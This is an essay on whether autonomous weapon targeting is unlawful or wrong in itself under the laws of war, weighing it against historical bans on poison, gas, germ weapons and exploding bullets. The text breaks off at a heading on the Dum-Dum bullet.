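# Could some autonomous targeting functions be wrong in themselves under the laws of war?

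## What it means for a weapon to be unlawful in itself

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), govern how people may fight once an armed conflict has begun. They bind both sides, whoever started the war. Most of them regulate conduct, such as whom fighters may attack, how much harm to civilians they may accept, and how they must treat prisoners. A much smaller group bans particular weapons or ways of fighting altogether. These bans cover poison, expanding bullets, lasers built to blind, and the order to take no prisoners, which lawyers call the denial of quarter.

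For more than a decade, governments meeting in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have debated what to do about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Many critics fear that these weapons would make mistakes. Some go further and hold that it would be wrong for a machine to select and kill a person even if it erred no more often than a good soldier. Whether existing weapons bans support that stronger claim depends on why states adopted them, and comparing those reasons requires a few distinctions from law and moral philosophy.

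### The weapon and its use

Lawyers call weapons "means of warfare" and the ways of using them, or of fighting more generally, "methods of warfare." A means or method is unlawful in itself when the law forbids it in all circumstances because of what it is. For example, a soldier who releases mustard gas against enemy troops breaks the law even in an empty desert with no civilians nearby, and no amount of care could make the attack lawful. A soldier who shoots a prisoner with an ordinary rifle also commits a war crime, but because of the choice of target, and the rifle is still a lawful weapon.

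Chemical weapons have their own treaty, but two general tests apply to every weapon, including those that no treaty names. Both tests are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main modern rules on weapons and attacks.

Article 35(2) protects combatants by forbidding weapons and methods of a nature to "cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning harm beyond what a legitimate military aim requires. The idea goes back to nineteenth-century bans on certain bullets. The test concerns the injury, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine fired the weapon.

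Article 51(4) protects civilians by forbidding indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires. A rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city fails the first test. A contagious disease fails the second, because an infection that starts in a barracks will spread beyond it.

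Strictly, Article 51(4) is a rule about attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), finds a matching rule about weapons in customary law, the state practice that binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. On the ICRC's reading, the rule bans a weapon unless its users can comply with the law in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A narrower reading would ban only a weapon with no lawful use. A weapon that works well in open desert but badly in towns could be banned on the ICRC's reading but not on the narrower one.

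Article 36 requires a state to apply these tests when it develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether using the weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state. A weapon whose use would be unlawful in all circumstances is unlawful in itself, and the state must not field it. If only some uses would be unlawful, the state may field the weapon with instructions that rule them out. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but its army reviews new weapons under its own regulation.

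### Absolute rules and the reasons for them

A rule without exceptions can still be justified by its results. Drink-driving laws forbid anyone over the limit to drive, including the driver who would have got home safely, because drunk drivers in general are expected to be more dangerous and are probably poor judges of whether they are the exception. A rule can also allow exceptions even if the reason for it doesn't depend on results. Many people think that breaking a promise is wrong apart from its effects, but would still break one to take an injured stranger to hospital.

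A proposal now before states has the same structure as the drink-driving law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) recommended a clause prohibiting "in all circumstances" any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC defends the clause partly with forecasts. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces to adopt them and fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire them. The ICRC has ethical objections too, but if the forecasts turned out wrong, the arguments based on them would weaken and the clause would still bind everyone who had signed it.

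Common lawyers call an act *malum in se* if it is wrong in itself, as murder is, and *malum prohibitum* if it is wrong only because a rule forbids it, such as driving on the left where the law requires driving on the right. *Malum in se* is a moral verdict on the act, while "unlawful in itself" describes how far a legal rule reaches, and one does not follow from the other. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 barred its parties, without exception, from mounting guns of more than sixteen inches on their battleships. The parties wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, and nobody thought larger guns were evil. An outright ban is therefore weak evidence that states thought a weapon's use was evil, and one has to look at the reasons they gave.

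### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The US Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Engaging a target means applying force to it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many states hold some version of it. A weapon can meet the definition even if a human supervisor can turn it off. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at whatever moves within a set area. Its commander can turn it off, but it selects and engages targets by itself, faster than anyone watching could react.

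Autonomy in this sense is a feature that many weapons can have, rather than a type of munition like a gas shell or an expanding bullet. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons include mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to strike), and the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The American version, the Phalanx, entered service in 1980. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

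An autonomous weapon can fall under an older ban for reasons unrelated to its autonomy. A system that sprayed nerve agent, for example, would be unlawful in itself because of the nerve agent. Anyone who thinks autonomy is the problem has to show what is wrong with the same system when it fires ordinary ammunition.

A definition can also settle the legal question in advance. The British defence ministry once called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no such systems and did not want any. Lundgren and Wood find the opposite fault in a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which describes an artificial agent that changes its own internal states and may also change its own rules of operation. They argue that no state could test such a weapon well enough to satisfy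 Article 36, or rely on aiming it as Article 51 requires, so the definition would make every autonomous weapon illegal. This criticism is a little unfair because the definition makes changing the rules optional, though a definition that required a weapon to reprogram itself in the field would beg the question.

On 4 September 2026 the Geneva experts' group adopted by consensus its own characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers combinations of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this is looser than earlier drafts, which referred to components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. In a network of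 sensors and computers, a device that harms nobody might now count as part of a weapon because it could pass data to one, and states might then have to review it under Article 36. It is unclear whether the group intended this.

### The functions within an attack

If autonomy is a feature, the useful question is which tasks a machine takes over. One can break an attack into six targeting functions:

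- Detect: sensors register that something is there, from its heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radar echo.
- Identify: the system compares those readings with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as marking a target. The radar signature of a type of tank is one such profile.
- Select: one of the things that fit the profile becomes the object of the attack.
- Judge expected civilian harm: the attacker estimates how many civilians the strike would hurt and whether the military gain could justify it.
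- Engage: the weapon applies force.
- Stop: the attacker suspends or cancels the attack if the target proves to be protected or the harm to civilians would be excessive.

A landmine detects, identifies, selects and engages a target with a single pressure plate, but it cannot judge civilian harm or call off an attack. The list of targeting steps in American air force doctrine (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) has no separate entry for either task. The law requires both, as Brehm (2019) points out in *Targeting people*, a note for the British campaign group Article 36. An attacker must be able to assess the expected harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. In an ICRC example of why stopping matters, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have gone back to carrying ordinary passengers before the weapon strikes.

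Selecting a target involves several steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes them using NATO's planning procedure. Staff officers put a possible target on a candidate list and check the intelligence behind it. They then assess whether it is a lawful military objective, estimate the incidental harm of attacking it, and rank it against other targets. Before firing, the crew must confirm that what they see is the listed target. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the late steps for the foreseeable future, such as matching what their sensors detect against a profile that people have set in advance. For example, a person would choose the category "enemy armoured vehicles in this valley", and the weapon would find vehicles that fit it.

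Much of the earlier work already goes through computers. According to press reports that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora system cross-references phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. Lawyers class it as decision support rather than a weapon because it applies no force and at least one person stands between its output and any strike. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* distinguishes weapons from decision support by whether the system selects targets without human intervention.

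These details matter to anyone who thinks machine killing is wrong in itself, because some step in the process must make it wrong. If that step is a machine identifying a human being as a target, the objection applies to Habsora as much as to a sentry gun. If the killing is wrong only when force follows with no person in between, the objection doesn't apply to Habsora, or perhaps to a gun whose operator presses a button to approve each shot after half a second's glance.

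### The equal-performance test

The equal-performance test is a way to find out what an objection is based on. The test is whether the objection would still hold if the machine obeyed the rules of war as well as a competent soldier would. The standard is a competent soldier rather than perfection because the law requires soldiers to do what is feasible, not to be infallible.

In an invented case, an army guards an ammunition depot with a trained sentry. Over a year, a thousand people come near the fence at night, among them farmers, lost drivers, deserters with their hands up and a few saboteurs. The sentry mistakes two harmless people for attackers and shoots them. The army then replaces the sentry with a gun that fires the same cartridge but detects, identifies, selects and engages targets by itself. The following year, with the same traffic, the gun also shoots two harmless people. It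 recognises raised hands as often as the sentry did, holds fire as often when there are bystanders, and lets as many saboteurs through.

The gun does as well as the sentry under both of the Protocol's general tests. Both fire the same cartridge and cause the same wound, so Article 35(2) gives no ground for treating them differently. Article 51(4) doesn't either, because the gun is as easy to direct at a military target as the sentry's rifle was. If there is still something wrong with the gun, the reason must come from the thinking behind one of the specific bans, from a broader appeal to humanity such as the Martens Clause (the treaty provision that invokes public conscience where no rule applies), or from moral philosophy.

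The most common objection is that machines make too many mistakes, and the ICRC's argument about wounded and surrendering soldiers is a version of it. It doesn't apply in the depot case, which assumes equal error rates. That assumption doesn't refute the objection, because nobody has shown that a gun can recognise surrender at a dark fence as well as a person can. The test shows that the objection is contingent, meaning that it depends on error rates, consequences or the present state of technology. Contingent objections can still be excellent reasons for a ban, as they are with drink-driving.

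Two refinements of the reliability objection are harder to classify. The first is that copies of the same software share the same faults, so one blind spot could cause deaths at a hundred depots in a night, whereas human sentries make different mistakes. This is still a point about results, and a fair comparison would have to assume equal results in the worst case as well as on average. The second is the ICRC's argument that a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore indiscriminate by nature. If the concern is that an opaque gun may fail in some new situation, this objection also depends on performance, and better testing would reduce it. If the ICRC means that an attacker owes an explanation however well the gun performs, the objection might still apply to a gun that performs as well as a sentry. But it would then need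 a separate defence, since a sentry's split-second judgement is not very transparent either.

Another objection is that such weapons make it easier to go to war. A government that can hold ground with machines puts fewer of its own soldiers at risk, and may fight wars it would otherwise have avoided. This objection passes the test in the narrow sense, because it holds even if the machine at the fence is as accurate as a human. But it is still contingent, because it depends on a forecast about governments, and the same forecast counts against cruise missiles, remotely piloted drones and good body armour. An intrinsic objection must therefore meet a stricter condition. It must still hold if the weapon works perfectly and leads to no worse results, in the war as a whole, than human fighters would.

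The remaining objection is that "Machines should not decide who lives or dies", the opening line of the ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026). Some people who say this mean that machines would decide badly, which is an objection about error rates. Others would object to the depot gun even after reading its record. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that military robots do not get hungry, are not afraid and would do a better job than humans. Even if he is right, that does not answer this second form of the objection. It is the only familiar objection that looks intrinsic, and its best-known version appeals to human dignity.

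It is also the least clear of them, because it is doubtful that the gun decides anything. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only "execute processes". The ICRC maintains in its own legal paper that a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack. At the depot, an officer chose the place, the hours and the target profile, and switched the gun on. No one made a decision about the particular person who walked up to the fence at three in the morning. If what the gun does is wrong in itself, it must be because no one made that decision, and the objector has to explain why this matters when the person was in no greater danger from the gun than from the sentry.

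## Poison, gas and biological weapons

The ban on poison is probably the oldest weapons ban still in force. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu text, excluded weapons "smeared with poison" from battle, and Greek and Roman writers called poisoning an enemy a violation of nature, as the political scientist Leonard Cole recounts in *The Poison Weapons Taboo* (1998). Poison looks like the best candidate for a weapon that is wrong in itself, but the jurists who turned the custom into law disagreed about why it was wrong. The most famous of them thought poison was no worse than a sword apart from the custom against it.

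### The jurists' reasons

Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist who taught at Oxford, gave nineteen reasons against poison in 1589. They included the secrecy and malice with which it works, according to *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a legal study of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Since he gave so many reasons, he seems to have been more confident that poison was wrong than he was in any one of them.

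Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 book shaped modern international law, separated the law of nature, which reason can discover without any agreement, from the law of nations, which peoples make by custom. He held that under the law of nature, anyone who may kill a man may do it with a sword or with poison. He thought it nobler to leave the victim a chance to defend himself, but said nobody owes that to a person who has deserved to die. But custom forbade poison, because peoples had a common interest in stopping the dangers of war from spreading. Grotius thought kings had probably started the custom, since arms protect a king better than they protect other men but don't protect him from poison. In common lawyers' terms, Grotius considered poison *malum prohibitum*, wrong because a rule forbade it.

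Emer de Vattel, a Swiss diplomat writing in 1758, held that poisoning broke the law of nature as well. His argument was largely about results. We judge an act criminal, he wrote, because the practice of it would be destructive to mankind, and once armies used poison, even the most just ruler could not guard against it. He dealt separately with poisoned blades and bullets, which involve no secrecy. He argued that a soldier has to strike an enemy to stop him, but a man who is already disabled need not also die of the wound. This is an early form of the rule against superfluous injury. Vattel also predicted that the enemy would copy the practice, so both sides would suffer more and neither would gain.

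Vattel's remarks on poisoning wells are the most puzzling. Other writers had said that it was wrong because it killed innocent people. Vattel replied that this was an additional reason but not the true one, since navies fire on enemy ships that have neutral passengers aboard. He did not say what the true reason was. Both he and Grotius allowed an army to cut off a town's water, and Grotius added that custom even allowed it to make the water undrinkable without poison, for example with corpses. A besieger could therefore make a garrison die of thirst but not poison it. This may be because thirsty soldiers know what is happening and can surrender, whereas a man who drinks from a poisoned well learns of the attack too late to respond.

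The modern rule does not include this reasoning. Francis Lieber, a German-American jurist, drafted a code for the Union armies in the American Civil War, and its Article 70 (1863) "wholly excluded" poison from modern warfare, in wells, in food or on weapons. Under the code, anyone who used poison put himself outside the law and customs of war. Article 23(a) of the Hague Regulations, the rules on land warfare that states adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, forbids armies to use poison or poisoned weapons. According to SIPRI, the delegates took the phrase from an unratified draft of 1874 without discussing it.

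The next paragraph of Article 23 bans treacherous killing, and some lawyers inferred that poison was unlawful only as a form of treachery. Josef Kunz therefore argued that gas was legal if an army released it openly. SIPRI rejects the inference, and is right about the law, because the two bans are in separate paragraphs and the ban on poison also covers its open use. The British military manual, for example, prohibits an army from poisoning a well even if it posts a notice warning the enemy.

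Most of the old reasons for banning poison do not apply to the depot gun of the previous section. The gun involves no treachery, because it can stand in plain view, and hiding it is no more treacherous than a sniper hiding. An intruder is not defenceless in the way a poisoned man is, because he can take cover, shoot back or raise his hands, and the gun recognises raised hands as often as the sentry did. A gun that could not recognise surrender would be more like poison, but it would also perform worse than the sentry.

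Grotius's point about kings may apply better to autonomous targeting. If cheap drones could find a particular minister by face and kill him, governments would have the same reason to ban them that kings had to ban poison. Such a ban would be an agreement for mutual safety, and it would not cover the depot gun. Modern defenders of the remaining reason, dishonour, have turned it into an argument about shared risk.

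### Gas and germs

At the Hague conference of 1899, states also agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such a projectile. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it did not matter much. The ban bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined either side.

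In April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that this was lawful because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles, and that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) collects the arguments on both sides. Sir Charles Ferguson, a British corps commander, called gas "a cowardly form of warfare" but concluded that Britain would have to use it too, which it did.

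The claim that gas was humane had some evidence behind it. Harry Gilchrist, an American colonel who wrote the US Army's 1928 comparison of casualties, proposed measuring a weapon's humaneness by the suffering at the time of injury, the lasting effects and the share of the injured who died. Gas did well on the last measure. Of roughly 1.29 million gas casualties in the war, about 93 per cent survived, although about 12 per cent were permanently disabled.

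After a gas attack, Ernest Shepard, a company sergeant major in the Dorset Regiment, wrote in his diary that his men had "died like rats in a trap, instead of heroes". He added that the regiment would have minded less if it had lost as many men in actual fighting, and that it would now take no prisoners. This is good evidence that people object to the manner of death, apart from the number of deaths. It is weaker evidence that they object to gas itself, because Shepard also described men vomiting and rolling on the ground in agony, and a painless gas would have removed part of his complaint.

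After the war, chemical companies and the armies' own gas departments inadvertently strengthened the case for banning gas by exaggerating what it could do to cities. The companies wanted tariffs, and the departments wanted to avoid being closed. Opponents of gas repeated these claims. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban anyway. Price and Tannenwald think it passed because delegates believed the ban was neither new nor important. The treaty never came into effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare".

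The older ban on poison extended easily to germs. Before the nineteenth century people did not clearly distinguish disease from poison, as Cole notes, and the drafters of 1874 had meant the word "poison" to cover the spreading of disease. But the case against biological weapons differs from the case against gas. SIPRI points out that armies in the First World War confined gas mostly to enemy soldiers, whereas germs attract militaries because they are contagious, slow to act and hard to detect, and these properties also endanger civilians. SIPRI grants that a biological attack might occasionally affect only troops. The absolute ban therefore covers some attacks that might not endanger civilians, just as the drink-driving law covers some drivers who would not cause an accident.

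The 1925 Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but allowed states to keep stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and holding biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did the same for chemical ones. The 1972 convention describes the use of biological weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Cole observes that earlier treaties on nuclear tests or weapons in space had not called violations uncivilised or unconscionable.

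Iraq used gas heavily in its war with Iran in the 1980s. It did not admit this until the last year of the war, when it claimed self-defence but said it supported the general rule. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo, since both sides denied using gas and Syria then agreed to join the 1993 convention. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that many commentators held the same view, even though the threatened American, French and British strikes had not happened and prosecutions looked unlikely.

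That reading was too generous, because international investigators later attributed further sarin and chlorine attacks to the Syrian government, which continued to deny them. A government that lies about using gas knows that others will condemn it, but its lies don't show what, if anything, makes gas worse than shellfire.

### Whether revulsion caused the ban

Revulsion at gas is some evidence that using it is intrinsically wrong if people banned gas because they saw that it was wrong, but the revulsion cannot be the reason for the ban if the ban caused it.

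The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum proposed that humans have an inborn aversion to toxic substances, which would have helped their ancestors survive. Price and Tannenwald reject this and trace the taboo on chemical weapons through a series of accidents: a ban on a weapon that did not yet exist, an industry campaign that backfired, and a clause that delegates thought unimportant. Each later agreement cited the earlier ones as its authority. They think the agreements of the 1920s would probably have failed without the 1899 declaration.

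They also describe how the acceptable arguments for gas changed. In the Senate debate on the 1925 Protocol, David Reed objected that the treaty would make Americans shoot and bayonet their next "savage" enemy instead of "blinding them for an hour or so until we could disarm them". Italy in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s had every reason to make a similar argument, but neither defended gas as humane. In *Rules of Engagement*, a BackStory history programme, Price attributes much of the change to the long disuse of gas. He says the public grew used to pictures of bombed civilians but never to pictures of gassed ones.

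The usual rival explanation is that deterrence kept armies from using gas in the Second World War, because they feared gas in return. Price and Tannenwald answer that the United States did not gas Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands, where gas would have worked well and Japan posed no threat of retaliation. They also ask why fear of retaliation should have stopped gas but not the firebombing of cities. These are good points, but Japan's use of gas in China, against an enemy that could not reply in kind, supports the deterrence explanation.

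There is less evidence that the taboo against poison in general has a purely political origin. People condemned poison in the abstract long before there was a chemical industry, and *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (2016), a study of imagery in Western literature, concludes that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on that older taboo. The anthropological record that Cole reviews is mixed. The !Kung of south-west Africa hunted with poisoned arrows but did not use them in war, while the Yanomami of South America reportedly fought with them routinely. Cole attributes the taboo to a mixture of biology and culture, which seems right but does not explain much.

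Most likely, an old dislike of poison gave people a way to condemn gas, and law and disuse then made that condemnation strong enough to restrain armies. Revulsion alone did not restrain them in 1915, when Ferguson recommended gas even though it disgusted him.

None of this proves that gas is not wrong in itself, since people can learn a true moral belief from a law. But it does mean that the strength of today's feeling is poor evidence of intrinsic wrong. The same would be true of autonomous weapons. If states banned them now, people might find the idea of them sickening in fifty years, whether or not the first objections were sound. Conditions for this are less favourable than they were for gas, because autonomous weapons have no comparable record of disuse. Navies have relied on the Phalanx gun for decades. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*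 (2023), lists Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where forces had recently attacked with weapons that have a fully autonomous mode.

### Retaliation and tear gas

Many states, including Britain and France, joined the 1925 Protocol on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first. For those states, the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gas is wrong in itself. By contrast, no government has reserved a right to rape enemy civilians if its own civilians are raped. Vattel had praised the Romans for taking a stricter position on poison and refusing to use it in reprisal even against a treacherous enemy.

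One can defend the reservations as deterrence. A state might think gas evil and still threaten to use it, hoping the threat would stop anyone from using it. Reprisals were also an ordinary part of the older laws of war. Vattel allowed a commander, in extreme cases, to hang prisoners because the enemy had hanged some, though he did not think killing prisoners was harmless. The reservations therefore show that states did not treat the ban as absolute, but not that they saw nothing wrong with gas. Around 1970 the United States renounced biological weapons outright but gave up only the first use of chemical ones. The 1993 convention bans chemical weapons for its parties "under any circumstances", including in retaliation.

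The 1899 declaration also did not protect peoples outside the agreement. In 1919 Winston Churchill wrote that he strongly favoured using gas against "uncivilised tribes". He had mild gases partly in mind, and thought they would save lives by spreading terror. Italy later argued that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Someone who believes an act is wrong in itself would object to it whether or not the victim's government had signed a treaty or met European standards, so these exceptions suggest that many officials regarded the ban as a courtesy between equals.

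The 1993 convention lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas on a crowd of students, but forbids soldiers to use them "as a method of warfare", even against enemy troops they could lawfully shoot. If using chemicals on a human body were wrong in itself, the police would be doing wrong too.

The usual reasons for the distinction are about consequences. Soldiers who see a cloud coming cannot tell tear gas from nerve gas and may respond with something lethal. Armies can also use tear gas to drive people into the open and then shoot them, as American forces did in Vietnam. These are good reasons for a simple rule, but they depend on how armies use tear gas and how soldiers respond to it.

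Mattox ends by imagining better chemicals: one that affects only its intended targets, one that puts enemies to sleep while soldiers handcuff them, and one that kills instantly and painlessly. This amounts to an equal-performance test for gas. The 1993 convention would ban all three as weapons of war, but the objections of 1915 would hardly apply to them. Real sleeping gas has worked far less well. More than 120 hostages died in 2002 when Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege. Mattox worries that the ideal agents would make killing too easy, which is again a worry about consequences.

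Poison and gas may still be wrong in themselves. They work through things a person cannot stop doing, such as drinking and breathing, and one might think it degrading to use those needs to kill someone. If that is the intrinsic wrong, it doesn't extend to the depot gun, which fires an ordinary bullet.

### Wallach's comparison with rape and germ warfare

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, has proposed that states classify autonomous weapons used for offensive purposes as *mala in se*, the category in which he places rape and biological weapons. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), he gives four grounds, which do not all have the same force:

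- **Discrimination.** Machines cannot tell combatants from civilians well enough. This is a claim about performance, so it fails the equal-performance test.
- **Proportional judgement.** Machines cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gain. As Wallach states it, this too is a claim about what machines are able to do.
- **Empathy.** If empathy matters because it makes soldiers hold their fire, a machine that held its fire as often would answer the objection. If a killer must feel empathy for the killing to be permissible, the objection is intrinsic, but it also condemns a frightened or indifferent soldier who shoots a lawful target.
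- **Responsibility.** Machines cannot answer for what they do, so handing them life-and-death decisions is immoral. This does not depend on error rates. But a rifle cannot answer for what it does either, so the argument needs the further premise that the machine, unlike the rifle, makes the decision.

Wallach treats even the objection about responsibility as provisional. He writes that if robots one day become ethical actors that people can hold responsible, we can begin debating whether they are still machines and whether they deserve some kind of legal personhood. That may be a long way off. But rape would not become acceptable if technology improved, so an objection that might lapse in this way does not fit the comparison well.

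Wallach's exceptions cause more trouble for his principle. Some are consistent with it, such as systems that shoot down missiles or attack unmanned submarines, because they do not target people. But he also expects that states would probably accept autonomous weapons that protect refugees, which would presumably have to shoot attackers, and he leaves open the use of autonomous weapons in combat zones without civilians. Nobody drafts exceptions of this kind to the ban on rape. Wallach also lists, among the obstacles to a ban on autonomous weapons, that people regard some uses of them as morally acceptable or obligatory because they save soldiers' lives.

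Biological weapons are the closer comparison. Wallach's case for a ban relies heavily on unpredictability. He argues that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, that learning systems change after testing, and that the danger grows with the power of the munition. These concerns resemble the worry that a contagious disease will spread beyond the soldiers it was used against. They could justify banning autonomous control of nuclear weapons, a ban he wants all states to accept as a starting point. They give much less reason to ban a well-tested gun that has a fixed target profile and covers a short fence.

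Wallach acknowledges that the label has a political purpose. He wants states to agree first on the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, and to argue about definitions afterwards. He notes that people's sense of evil changes, and that the ancient Romans saw nothing evil in slavery. This fairly answers the objection that autonomous weapons cannot be evil because few people yet think they are. But the case against slavery rests on what it does to the enslaved person, while three of Wallach's four grounds are mainly about what machines cannot yet do.

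Wallach also thinks a ban would be worthwhile even if some states broke it, because the use of chemical and biological weapons by Iraq and Syria did not lead other states to adopt them. But Cole reports that after the world failed to stop Iraq in the 1980s, more countries than ever began developing such weapons, and that by the mid-1990s as many as 25 had chemical programmes. Wallach's claim holds up better for battlefield use than for stockpiling.

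### Honour and shared risk

The medieval historian William of Malmesbury despised archers who used poisoned arrows because they owed their kills to luck and venom rather than courage. Some modern critics make a similar argument about machines. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued in 2013 that honour requires people to risk sacrifice. A machine that fights without a human operator risks nobody's life on its own side, so on their view its killing cannot be honourable. Ozlem Ulgen argued in 2020 that killing at a distance "creates a hierarchy of human dignity", because an army that replaces its soldiers with machines places their dignity above that of the people it targets.

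Unlike most of Wallach's grounds, this objection passes the equal-performance test. At the depot, only the sentry, not the gun, could have died at the fence, however similar their records. The objection also seems to hold even if the war as a whole goes no worse.

Heller replies that this argument is far too broad. If killing is wrong unless the killer risks his life, then most killing in modern war is wrong, with or without autonomy. Armies developed high-altitude bombing, long-range missiles, drones and sniping so that they could kill without exposing their own people. One could add artillery, which has killed from beyond the enemy's sight for more than a century.

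A determined critic could accept that conclusion and condemn the bombers as well. A critic might also say the difference is one of degree, since return fire can kill a gun crew but a machine has no life to lose. But the objection to riskless killing isn't specific to autonomous weapons, because a drone pilot on another continent is about as safe as the officer who switches on the depot gun, and perhaps safer, since the officer may be sleeping a hundred metres from the fence.

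It also doesn't fit the history of poison very well. A man who creeps into an enemy camp to poison its well runs a greater risk than most gunners, and the laws of war condemn him anyway. Vattel condemned him too, but praised the soldier who steals into the camp at night and stabs the general in his tent. Both men risked their lives, so Vattel distinguished them by the means they used and the danger of letting its use spread.

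Heller also doubts that a commander should want soldiers to face avoidable danger. He cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that the just action does not require. Strawser concludes that armies ought to fight remotely whenever they can. Under this principle, it would be wrong to post a sentry at the depot if a gun could guard it just as well.

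The principle applies only to people carrying out a just action, so an aggressor who wants to spare his troops cannot rely on it. It also assumes that removing the soldier does not shift the risk to someone else. If the gun shot more farmers than the sentry had, the sentry's risk would have been necessary to protect them. Strawser's argument for machines is therefore strongest in the case the equal-performance test describes, and weaker where the machine performs worse.

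Johnson and Axinn also argue that honour is useful, because an army that ignores the laws of war may make its enemies hate it so much that peace becomes impossible for a long time. Heller answers that a machine that obeyed those laws would give no such cause for hatred. Shepard's diary suggests that this answer is incomplete, because he was enraged partly by the way his men had died, and his regiment responded by refusing to take prisoners. People under fire from machines might react in the same way even if the machines broke no rules. That would be a practical reason to keep a human sentry at the fence, and it would depend on how the enemy felt.

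## Exploding and expanding bullets

Vattel objected to poisoned blades because a disabled man need not also die of his wound. In 1868 governments based a treaty about bullets on this objection, which later became the general rule against superfluous injury.

### The Russian bullet and the 400-gramme limit

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded when it struck something hard. Its main purpose was to blow up ammunition wagons, according to an introductory note to the *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*. In 1867 the Russians modified the bullet to explode on soft material such as the human body. Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002) write in *New wars, new weapons?* that the Tsar recognised the danger this posed to troops and invited other states to a military commission in St Petersburg.

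The resulting treaty, the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (1868), gives its reasons in a short argument:

1. The only legitimate object of states in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.
2. To do that, it is enough to disable as many men as possible.
3. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that object.
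4. Using such weapons would therefore be contrary to the laws of humanity.

The parties then renounced, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grammes that was explosive or carried an inflammable charge.

This argument accepts killing, even painful killing, but condemns injury that gains the attacker nothing. An ordinary bullet in the chest usually takes a man out of the fight, so a bullet that explodes inside him adds suffering for no military purpose. An artillery shell, however, has to explode to be useful, because the explosion may disable several men or wreck a gun. The 400-gramme limit roughly separated rifle bullets, which weighed a few tens of grammes, from artillery shells. The treaty therefore did not protect soldiers from shell fragments, even though a fragment might cause just as much suffering as an exploding bullet.

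The 400-gramme limit has not lasted. Air forces came to fire explosive shells well under that weight at enemy aircraft. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) gives the ICRC's summary of the customary rule, which sets no weight limit and prohibits the use against people of bullets that explode within the human body.

Inflicting useless suffering is about as close to an intrinsic wrong as anything the laws of war prohibit. But whether a particular bullet inflicts it is a factual question, and governments disagreed about the answer in 1899.

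### The Dum-Dum bullet

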